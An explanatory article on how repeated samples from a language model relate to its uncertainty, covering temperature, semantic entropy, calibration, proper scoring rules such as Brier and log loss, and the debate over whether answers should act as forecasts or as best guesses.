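# When a language model's sampling variability should reflect real uncertainty

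## Repeated samples, calibration and how models are tuned

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. If someone asks it 100 times, the model might answer "Paris" 70 times, "Lyon" 20 times and "Nice" 10 times. These frequencies estimate the model's answer distribution, the probabilities with which it gives each distinct answer to one prompt.

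Researchers can compare how often a model gives each answer with how often that answer is true, much as a forecaster can compare a 70% chance of rain, given on many days, with how often it rained. How much this comparison means depends on why the answers vary and on how the model was trained, since the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant usually make its answers agree more.

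### From tokens to answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are fragments often three or four characters long. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a token with probability 0.5 followed by one with probability 0.9 gives a combined probability of 0.45.

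Temperature is a setting that changes the draw. It divides every logit before the softmax, so that token *i*, with logit *z*ᵢ, gets the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 52%, 28% and 20%. The tokens keep their order at every temperature above 0, but the gaps between their probabilities change. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes temperature 0 as a collapse onto the token with the highest logit.

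Temperature 1 is the natural setting for sampling from the model's own distribution, because dividing the logits by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature, the spread of the answers partly reflects the experimenter's choice of setting. Ten identical answers at temperature 0 are not evidence of confidence, since a model whose most likely token had only a 30% probability at every step would also produce them.

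Two further settings, top-k and top-p, discard improbable tokens before the model samples. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, sampled at temperature 1 and discarded nothing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also used temperature 1 but applied both filters. Filtering removes some rare answers, so it tends to understate the spread a little.

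Users of some commercial models can no longer choose the sampling temperature. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning mode is also always on, so repeated samples can differ in their reasoning as well as their answers. The probability that the model answers "Paris" is then the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in that answer.

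### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting sampled answers correctly requires grouping those that mean the same thing. Suppose ten samples for "What is the capital of France?" include four of "Paris", two of "It's Paris", one of "The capital of France is Paris", two of "Lyon" and one of "Nice". A program that compares strings would count five different answers, the most common with a 40% share, while a person would count three, with Paris at 70%.

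Farquhar and colleagues automated the person's judgement by grouping two answers together if, in the context of the question, each implies the other. Their procedure compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group where the implication holds in both directions, or starts a new group if there is no match. GPT-3.5 judged the implications. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had a second model reduce each long answer to a short standard form and then merge the forms that meant the same. For mathematics, they extracted the final results and compared those.

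Entropy condenses the grouped distribution into one number for its spread. In bits, the formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the distinct answers. For seven "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Nice":

*H* = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits.

Ten identical answers would give 0 bits, and an even split among three cities 1.58. Without the grouping, the five strings in the example give 2.12 bits, so nearly half of the apparent uncertainty would be uncertainty about wording. (Farquhar and colleagues define entropy with natural logarithms. In those units 1.16 bits is 0.80.)

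The grouping matters in practice. Farquhar and colleagues took random pairs of one right and one wrong answer across 30 combinations of task and model, and checked which had the lower entropy. The right answer did 79% of the time when they measured entropy over meanings and 69% when they measured it over token sequences, compared with 50% by chance. But the grouping can go wrong. When they asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The procedure put these in separate groups, and so measured uncertainty where there was probably none.

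Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model's true probability of answering "Paris" is 70%, the share in ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so getting "Paris" six or eight times would be unremarkable. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples per question, which reduces the standard error to about 6 points.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Nakkiran and colleagues take the share of the most common answer (the mode) as the model's confidence and check the mode against the reference answer. A model is calibrated in this sense if the mode is right 70% of the time on questions where it has a 70% share. It is overconfident if the mode is right less often than its share implies.

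A reliability table makes the comparison. The numbers below are invented, for a model with 1,000 questions:

| Share of samples on the mode | Questions | Mode correct | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 98 | 49% | 1 point |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 500 | 375 | 75% | 15 points |

This model is close to calibrated when its samples are split and clearly overconfident when they mostly agree. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each row, and here it is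 10.7 points.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence isn't useful. The invented model is right on 653 of its 1,000 questions. If it put 65.3% on its top answer every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not show which answers were more likely to be wrong. This is one reason to use scoring rules, which are computed from the probabilities on each question.

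Calibration is measured over a set of questions, not a single answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" in 70% of samples. The fact that Paris is correct doesn't show that 70% was too low, because an event with a 70% chance should happen most of the time. If the model's most frequent answer were wrong, that wouldn't show miscalibration either, since a model calibrated at 70% is wrong on about three in ten such questions. Testing calibration requires comparing the model's probabilities with how often its answers are correct over many questions. Even with 100 questions at the 70% level, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

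Whether a model is calibrated also depends on the set of questions, so a claim of calibration needs to name them. A model might be 10 points overconfident on history and 10 points underconfident on geography, and it would look perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. Nakkiran and colleagues include the choice of questions in their definition of calibration. They would expect a model that is well calibrated on ordinary trivia to behave differently on TruthfulQA, a collection built around common human misconceptions.

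### How a base model becomes a tuned model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but has no strong tendency to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses.

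Preference optimisation uses comparisons in which a rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses get high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and shifts the language model's probability towards the preferred response in each pair and away from the rejected one.

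Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is used where software can check the result. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics or programming. A program tests each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

A tuned model is a base model that has gone through one or more of these later stages. Where developers release the intermediate versions, researchers can sample from each and see at which stage the answers changed. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

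None of the training stages is designed to produce good probabilities for whole answers. Baldelli and colleagues go further, writing that neither pretraining nor the later stages give a model any incentive towards calibrated outputs. Nakkiran and colleagues hold that calibration emerges from pretraining as a by-product of predicting tokens well. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they define calibration differently. Nakkiran and colleagues mean that confidence matches accuracy, while Baldelli and colleagues mean that samples match a distribution the user asked for, such as random numbers from a bell curve. A model could easily have one property without the other.

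### Ignorance, chance and free choice

Three prompts could each produce answers that split 70%, 20% and 10% across repeated samples. The first asks for the capital of a country. The second describes a bag with seven red balls, two blue and one green, and asks for the colour of a ball that someone is about to draw. The third asks for the name of any French city. The entropy is 1.16 bits in all three cases, but it has a different cause in each.

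The answers about the capital vary because the model lacks knowledge. The country has only one capital, so more training or a reference book could reduce the entropy to zero with no loss. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty.

If a ball is drawn at random from a bag in which 70% of the balls are red, nobody can know more about its colour before the draw than these proportions. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as variability that no amount of further training could remove, and the draw fits that definition. A model that always answers "red" will be right 70% of the time, although its samples always agree. If that agreement is treated as the model's confidence, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though it may have the proportions exactly right.

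The French city prompt leaves the model a free choice. Paris, Lyon and Nice are all correct, so the most common answer has a 70% share of the samples and an accuracy of 100%. A reliability table would show this as severe underconfidence, even though nothing is wrong. A model that always said "Paris" would be equally correct, so accuracy is the wrong measure for this kind of prompt. If the user wanted a *random* city, the samples should be checked for whether they spread out as requested. Baldelli and colleagues have such requests for randomness in mind.

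Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how well uncertainty measures work when a model's answers can vary either because it doesn't know or because several answers are acceptable. They rewrote questions so that the same subject matter appeared once with a single right answer and once with several acceptable ones, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They then applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models and scored how well each measure identified wrong answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Averaged over the models, every measure did worse on the questions with several acceptable answers. The score for entropy over meanings fell from 0.589 to 0.429. The score for asking the model to write down its confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262, so the problem also affects methods that don't count samples.

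Samples may also differ because the question is ambiguous. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) gives the example of South Africa, which has three capitals, one for each branch of government. Asking the user which capital they mean would resolve the ambiguity. Some authors call this aleatoric uncertainty as well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, for instance, apply the term to both under-specified questions and questions with several valid answers, which can call for quite different behaviour.

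Agreement between samples is no easier to interpret than variation. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method does not detect errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception it picked up from its training data. Tuning can make agreement harder still to interpret. Suppose a base model answers a factual question with "Paris" in seven samples out of ten, and its tuned descendant does so in all ten. The tuned model may have better grounds for the answer. Or tuning may have favoured settling on one answer regardless of the grounds, and would have done the same if the base model's most frequent answer had been "Lyon". The ten samples would look identical in both cases, so their agreement alone can't show which explanation is right.

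## How to score a set of samples as a forecast

Reliability tables ignore how a model divides its probability among the answers below the top one, and a model with uninformative confidence can pass them perfectly. Scoring rules address both problems. A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability for each possible answer, along with the true answer, and returns a numerical score. For a language model, the probabilities are its answer distribution on one question, and the true answer is the reference answer. An analyst then averages the scores over many questions.

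### Log loss, Brier loss and accuracy

Write *p*(*y*) for the probability of the true answer. Log loss is −log₂ *p*(*y*). Brier loss codes the true answer as 1 and every other answer as 0, then adds up the squared distances between these codes and the probabilities. Multiplying out the squares gives

Brier loss = 1 − 2*p*(*y*) + Σ*p*²,

where the sum runs over all answers. Accuracy is 1 if the most probable answer is true and 0 otherwise.

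Suppose the model answers "Paris" 70% of the time, "Lyon" 20% and "Nice" 10%. If Paris is correct, its Brier loss is 0.14, its log loss is 0.51 bits and its accuracy is 1. If Lyon is correct, its Brier loss is 1.14, its log loss is 2.32 bits and its accuracy is 0. Lower losses are better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the main reference on the subject, defines scores as rewards, so its formulas have the opposite signs. Most newer work uses losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

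A score is proper if a forecaster can't improve her expected result by reporting anything other than the probabilities she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report makes her expected result worse. Two possible answers, A and B, are enough to show the difference. Suppose A is true with probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. Her Brier loss is 2(1 − *p*)² if A is true and 2*p*² if B is, so she can expect

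*q* × 2(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × 2*p*² = 2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on her report. The term before it is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so Brier loss is strictly proper.

Her expected log loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is proportional to (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it. The expected loss therefore has its only minimum at *p* = *q*, so log loss is strictly proper too.

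Accuracy, by contrast, is proper but not strictly proper. If *q* is 70%, every report above 50% makes A the top answer and has an expected accuracy of 70%. No report does better than the honest one, but reports of 51% and 100% do just as well.

The table shows what various reports earn when A is true 70% of the time.

| Reported chance of A | Accuracy of top answer | Chance that one sample is right | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss (bits) |
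|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 70% | 66% | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 70% | 69.6% | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0.60 | infinite |

A model that samples A and B in proportion to these odds is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always answers A is right 70% of the time. The second model is therefore better for anyone who reads one answer per question. But its distribution is a worse forecast, with an expected Brier loss of 0.60 against 0.42 for the first model.

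The chance that one sample is right is itself a scoring rule, since it is just the probability on the true answer. Gneiting and Raftery call it the linear score and show that it isn't proper, because it favours forecasts that exaggerate the most likely outcomes. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes the same objection to using the raw probability of the observed text to evaluate language models. (Damani and colleagues built a proper score into the training reward itself, in a method that *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes.)

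A theorem in Gneiting and Raftery's review explains the ties under accuracy. On a graph of expected loss against the true probability *q*, a forecaster who reports *q* has an expected Brier loss of 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is an arch that is 0 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. The expected loss from a fixed report *p* is a straight line that touches the arch at *q* = *p* and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between them is the extra expected loss from reporting *p* instead of *q*. Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem is that a score is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a curved arch in this way. For the error rate, the arch has two straight sides that meet at a peak. A line that touches it at 70% runs along the whole side from 50% to 100%, so all reports in that range have the same expected loss.

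Log loss and Brier loss differ most when a forecast gives the correct answer almost no probability, because Brier loss can't exceed 2 while log loss has no upper limit. If the correct answer doesn't appear among ten samples, its estimated probability is zero and the log loss is infinite, even if the model would have given that answer one time in twenty. Brier loss is therefore usually more practical when only samples are available.

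Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores can be compared directly only on the same set of cases, since some sets are harder to predict than others. A base model and its tuned version should therefore be scored on the same questions. Meteorologists often rescale a score so that 0 means no better than a reference forecast and 1 means perfect. These "skill scores" are generally improper even when the original score is proper.

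### Reliability, resolution and sharpness

An average loss of 0.23 could come from badly calibrated probabilities or from hard questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two. For a yes-or-no event, such as whether the model's top answer is right, his formula is

Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. It is high when the model's confidence separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it doesn't depend on confidence.

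For the invented model with 1,000 questions, the reliability term is 0.0143, the resolution 0.0109 and the uncertainty 0.2266, which gives a loss of 0.2300. (These figures follow the meteorologists' convention of counting only the squared error on the event itself, which is half the sum over both outcomes.) A forecaster who always gave the model's overall accuracy, 65.3%, would have a loss of 0.2266. The model does slightly worse than this forecast, which has no information about individual questions, because its overconfidence adds more to the loss than its resolution subtracts. Replacing its confidence levels of 50%, 70% and 90% with the accuracy at each level (49%, 60% and 75%) would reduce the loss to 0.2157.

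The split requires only these three losses. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that reliability is the original loss minus the recalibrated loss, and resolution is the constant forecast's loss minus the recalibrated loss. The same subtractions work for any score, but the result depends on the recalibration. If there are nearly as many confidence levels as questions, the accuracy at each level is mostly noise, and the paper recommends smoother corrections such as logistic regression. If finely varying confidences are grouped into a few bins, the three terms may not add up to the loss of the original forecasts.

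*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to every strictly proper score and to any finite list of possible answers. Open questions don't share a list of possible answers ("Paris" is a candidate for only a few of them), so the split is easiest to apply to whether the model's top answer is right. This leaves out how the model divides its probability among the other answers.

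Bröcker also proves that a recalibrated forecast has the best expected score of any forecast derived from the original. But he warns that the score can rank two uncalibrated forecasters in either order, even if one has all the other's information and more. A tuned model's forecasts could therefore contain more information than its base model's and still have a worse Brier loss because they have become overconfident, and comparing raw losses can't rule this out.

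Resolution is close to what forecasters call sharpness, but sharpness measures only how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They motivate the rule with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round a computer draws a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster sees μ and forecasts the second curve exactly. Another never sees μ and always forecasts a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the overall distribution of outcomes.

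Both forecasters pass a standard calibration test, which checks whether outcomes fall equally often in each equally probable slice of the forecast. Rank histograms are a version of this test for samples. Two other forecasters, with errors deliberately added to their forecasts, also pass or very nearly pass, so the test can't show which forecaster has the best information. The first two differ in sharpness, since one forecasts a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 2, but sharpness is useful only if the forecasts are calibrated.

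### When the expected loss equals the entropy

A calibrated forecaster can calculate her expected loss before she learns any of the answers. Suppose she gives 70%, 20% and 10% to three answers, and on questions like this they really are true 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Her expected log loss is then the entropy of her own forecast, 1.16 bits. Her expected Brier loss is

1 − Σ*p*² = 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46,

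which acts as the entropy for the Brier loss. It is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and rises as the probability spreads out.

If the average loss differs from this figure by more than chance would explain, the forecasts are miscalibrated. Suppose the answers that get 70%, 20% and 10% are in fact true 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The expected Brier loss is then 0.68, which is 0.22 more than the forecaster's own entropy. For any true frequencies *q*, the gap is

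expected loss − own entropy = 2(Σ*p*² − Σ*pq*).

Σ*p*² is the chance that two independent samples from a language model agree with each other, and Σ*pq* is the chance that one sample agrees with the truth. In the example, they are 54% and 43%. A positive gap, where samples match each other more often than they match the truth, indicates overconfidence, and a negative gap indicates underconfidence.

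A model can have a gap of zero without being calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. A forecaster who gives a probability of one third to each of three answers always has a gap of zero, even when one of them is true half the time. Murphy's reliability term differs from the gap because it squares the errors, so they can't cancel. In the example, the reliability term for that forecast is only 0.06.

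### Entropy calibration in long texts

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, apply the log-loss version of this comparison to whole passages of text. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on text written by people. They tested base models from four families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples in each setting.

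The models' log loss per token on the human text stayed roughly level or fell slightly as the text went on. The entropy of their own text was much higher, and the difference grew with length. This is underconfidence by the definition above, but Cao and colleagues attribute it to accumulated errors. In training, a model predicts each token after a passage that a person wrote. When it generates text, it continues its own output, so one strange token makes the context less familiar and the next tokens less predictable.

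Larger models had nearly the same problem. For ordinary text, the difference shrank as model size to the power of only about −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues calculate that even if the power were −0.10, reducing the difference tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. They attribute the gap between text and code to ordinary text having a longer tail of rare words. In their simplified model, text goes wrong when a program emits a token that appeared only once in its training data. With *m* training tokens, the chance of this shrinks as *m* to the power 1/α − 1, where α measures how quickly word frequencies fall off. They measured α at about 1 for text, which makes the power nearly zero, and 1.5 for code, which makes it −0.33.

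Instruction tuning and sampling at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 both lowered the entropy and raised the log loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, the entropy fell below the log loss, so the models went from underconfident to overconfident. The size of the effect varied between model families, and developers' tuning methods differed in ways that Cao and colleagues couldn't control for. They also prove that a procedure could calibrate the entropy without raising the log loss if it could predict how much entropy would follow each candidate token. This procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token at every step.

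These results measure how well a model imitates human writing, including its wording. A tuned model with its own distinctive style will have a high log loss on Wikipedia, even if the dates and names in its answers are perfectly calibrated. The study shows that tuning can make a model's text more predictable than its fit to human text warrants, but it doesn't show that the model's factual answers are overconfident.

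### Estimating the loss from a few samples

All these formulas need the model's exact probabilities. For answers grouped by meaning, these are usually out of reach, because the probability of "Paris" is a total over every way of saying it. Two independent samples are nevertheless enough for an unbiased estimate of the Brier loss. If the samples are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the estimate is

1 − [*x*₁ = *y*] − [*x*₂ = *y*] + [*x*₁ = *x*₂],

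where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A sample matches the truth with probability *p*(*y*) and the two samples match each other with probability Σ*p*², so the average is exactly 1 − 2*p*(*y*) + Σ*p*². The estimate is 0 if either sample is right, 1 if they are wrong in different ways and 2 if they give the same wrong answer. For the 70/30 model it averages 0.42, and for the model that always answers A it averages 0.60, as it should.

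*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* uses this estimate, with the sign reversed, for models that can produce samples but not probabilities. The researchers checked it on ordinary language models, using sequences of one to four tokens. Across models and stages of training, the combined score correlated at −0.966 with log loss, so the two measures ranked models almost identically. The sequences were much shorter than most answers, but the algebra behind the estimate doesn't depend on length.

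With more than two samples, it is tempting to insert the observed shares into the Brier formula as if they were the model's probabilities. This inflates the loss. With *k* samples, the average excess is

(1 − Σ*p*²) / *k*,

because random variation makes the shares look more concentrated than the true probabilities. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derived an equivalent formula for weather forecasts. Weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs with rain as the chance of rain. The same paper explains that small sets of runs make a well-calibrated system look overconfident.

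This excess can make a calibrated model score worse than an overconfident one. When A is true 70% of the time and each question gets two samples, the 70/30 model has an expected loss of 0.42 + 0.21 = 0.63, while a model that always answers A has an expected loss of 0.60. The distribution with the lowest expected loss is 90/10 for two samples, 77/23 for four and 72/28 for ten, and it approaches 70/30 as the number of samples grows.

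Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives a still simpler example. If the chance of rain is 25%, a single random draw with that probability has an expected squared error of 3/8, while a forecast that never predicts rain has 1/4. He calls a score fair if the expected result is best when the samples come from the same distribution as the outcome. The usual Brier score isn't fair in this sense. Subtracting an estimate of the excess makes it fair, and in the notation used here the amount to subtract is

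(1 − Σ*f*²) / (*k* − 1),

where *f* stands for the observed shares. For seven "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Nice", with Paris correct, the uncorrected loss is 0.14 and the corrected loss is about 0.09. With two samples, the corrected formula is the same as the pair estimate above.

Ferro proves that no useful fair score exists for a single sample. With more samples, whether a score is fair depends on how the forecaster produces them. A forecaster who could choose the whole set would do better by submitting the best-scoring set than by sampling at random. A fair score therefore suits separate runs of a model with the same prompt. It may not suit ten answers that the model lists in one response, because each can depend on those before it, and Ferro shows that fair scores exist for only some kinds of dependence.

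Leaving out the correction biases comparisons of base and tuned models in favour of whichever varies less. With ten samples, a base model that splits 70/20/10 gets an average excess loss of 0.046, and a tuned model that always gives the same answer gets none. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where a similar correction doesn't change the ranking, because it is the same for every method compared on a given model and dataset. Those methods try to predict how often the model is right, which is estimated from the samples. The correction can change the order of two models with different answer distributions, because it differs between them.

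Whether to correct the score depends on its purpose. *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the forecast-evaluation package scoringrules, points out that a decision-maker usually has only the samples, not the distribution behind them. By default, the package therefore scores the samples as they are. Someone who will act on ten particular answers can do the same. A study of how tuning changes a model needs the fair version because it is about the underlying distribution.

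The share of samples that give the most common answer tends to overestimate the model's probability for that answer, which can distort reliability tables. Suppose a model is exactly split between two answers. The share of whichever answer appears more often will average 62% in ten samples and 56% in 50. If each answer is right half the time, the model is calibrated but appears overconfident by 12 points with ten samples and 6 points with 50. An analyst can avoid this by using half the samples to choose the top answer and the other half to estimate its share.

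Even when all the samples agree, the model's distribution is still uncertain. If a model gives its main answer with probability *p*, the chance that ten samples all produce it is *p*¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 74%. Ten identical answers are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with the model giving other answers up to about 26% of the time. Fifty identical answers reduce this limit to about 6%, and 100 reduce it to about 3%. Estimating an average over many questions takes far fewer samples per question. For the 70/30 model, two samples on each of 1,000 questions would estimate the Brier loss of 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.03.

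## Whether an answer should carry the model's uncertainty

Scoring rules treat a model's answer distribution as a forecast, but someone who asks for the capital of France just wants an answer. Researchers disagree about whether the model's answers should form a forecast anyway. Some hold that the spread of repeated answers should match the model's uncertainty. Others hold that an answer is a choice, that the best choice is usually the most probable answer, and that the model should express any doubt in its wording or by declining to answer.

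### Samples as beliefs

The case for letting samples vary is mostly practical, because several kinds of tool treat sample frequencies as probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues' error detector flags answers whose meaning changes between samples. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a method that puts a set of samples back into the prompt as the model's "belief state", so that their diversity can guide whether the model answers, abstains or asks the user a question. Developers who generate synthetic training data need varied examples in sensible proportions.

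Other researchers simulate consumers by having a model choose a product many times. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) shows that with unbiased sampling, the frequencies of these choices converge on the model's internal probabilities. This does not establish that those probabilities resemble the choices of real consumers.

Majority voting, where software samples a model many times and keeps the most common answer, supports this position less than it seems to. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% probability and one wrong answer the other 40%. A single sample is right 60% of the time, and the majority of 11 samples is right about 75% of the time. But a model that always gave its most probable answer would be right every time on this question, so voting mainly removes errors that sampling introduced. Voting is still useful for models that reason first, because no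 single line of reasoning reveals which final answer is the most probable overall. The usefulness of the vote's margin does depend on the frequencies matching the model's beliefs. An 11–0 vote is a sign of greater confidence than a 6–5 vote for the same answer only if the samples vary when the model is unsure.

### Answers as choices

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes the fullest case for the opposing view. It separates estimating a distribution, the task in pretraining, from predicting a response, the task when a user asks a question. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that favours heads. Someone who only wants to call the toss correctly should call heads every time. Her calls would match the coin's odds only if she estimated the odds correctly and also guessed in proportion to them, which would make her less accurate. So when a tuned model gives an answer more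 often than that answer is right, Wagner and Abend don't see a calibration failure, and they call comparing the two rates a "category error".

Choices also depend on what is at stake. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30% will take it on every day with a 40% chance, so judging her beliefs by how often she takes it on those days would suggest that she was certain of rain. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses decision theory to draw a weaker link between belief and choice. If an agent roughly maximises its expected utility, its probability of taking an action should rise with its belief in the outcome that favours that action, but the two needn't be equal.

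Both positions can be right because they concern different readers. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The table compares three models that have this information.

| Model's behaviour | Chance that one answer is right | What one answer tells the reader | What 100 answers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples A, B and C in proportion, without comment | 46% | One candidate, no odds | The odds of all three |
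| Always "A, with 60% confidence" | 60% | The best candidate and its odds | Nothing more |
| Always "A" | 60% | The best candidate, no odds | Nothing more |

The model that always answers "A, with 60% confidence" isn't overconfident, because A is right 60% of the time. But its answer never varies, so a reliability table that measured confidence by how often its samples agree would show 40 points of overconfidence. The model that always answers "A" without qualification is just as accurate but leaves out its uncertainty. The model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities reveals the odds only to someone who asks many times, and gives everyone else an answer that is less likely to be right.

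The charge of a category error goes too far in one respect, because tuned models don't always choose their best guess. If they did, their samples would always agree. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 tuned models on three sets of factual questions and found that the share of questions on which a model always gave the same answer ranged from 7% to 71%. These models therefore fall between the two policies. Wagner and Abend also concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they think further training can fix this.

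A related dispute concerns what a hedge should mean. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) hold in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. By that standard, the model that always answers "A, with 60% confidence" is hedging for no reason. Wagner and Abend reject the standard. They imagine two models that both give a man's birth date as March 22, 1958, but only the second adds that it isn't sure. If neither has a better guess, both should give that date every time, and the second model's doubt is about whether the date is right.

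An advantage of the standard Yona and colleagues propose is that anyone can check it without knowing the correct answer. But most readers want to know whether the model's answer is right, and they can't learn that just by asking the model the same question repeatedly.

### What different requests call for

Much of the disagreement goes away once the request is specified.

| Request | Example | What repeated answers should match |
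|---|---|---|
| A fact with one answer | "What is the capital of Australia?" | The model's belief, or its best guess every time with a stated probability |
| A draw from a named distribution | "Roll a fair die." | The named distribution |
| A member of a population | "Answer this survey as a random American adult." | The population's answers |
| A diagnosis from incomplete information | "I have a headache and a stiff neck. What is it?" | The same list of possibilities with their odds, or a question that would narrow them down |
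| A creative request | "Write a slogan for my bakery." | The range of good answers, with no correct frequencies |
| A refusal or other action | "Delete these accounts." | The same decision every time |

For a fact, either policy is reasonable, as long as whoever uses the output knows which one the model follows.

A draw from a named distribution has no best answer. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that every possible outcome is a valid draw, and what matters is how often each one comes up. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives the example of a model that leans slightly towards heads. If software always picks the most likely token, the model produces heads every time and can't simulate a coin. Small changes in wording can change the task. "Toss a coin that lands heads 70% of the time" calls for heads in 70% of samples, whereas "Predict how this coin will land" calls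 for heads in all of them. Wagner and Abend suggest that the model could instead write out the odds and let a program make the draw. This would suit models that can state a distribution but can't sample from it.

When a model plays a member of a population, its samples should match what people in that population say, even where they are wrong. Wagner and Abend use figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% weren't sure. A model playing random respondents should say "flat" about a tenth of the time, but it should never say so when answering an ordinary question about the Earth's shape. If the user asks what people believe, each answer should describe the whole split, because a single sampled opinion would hide the others.

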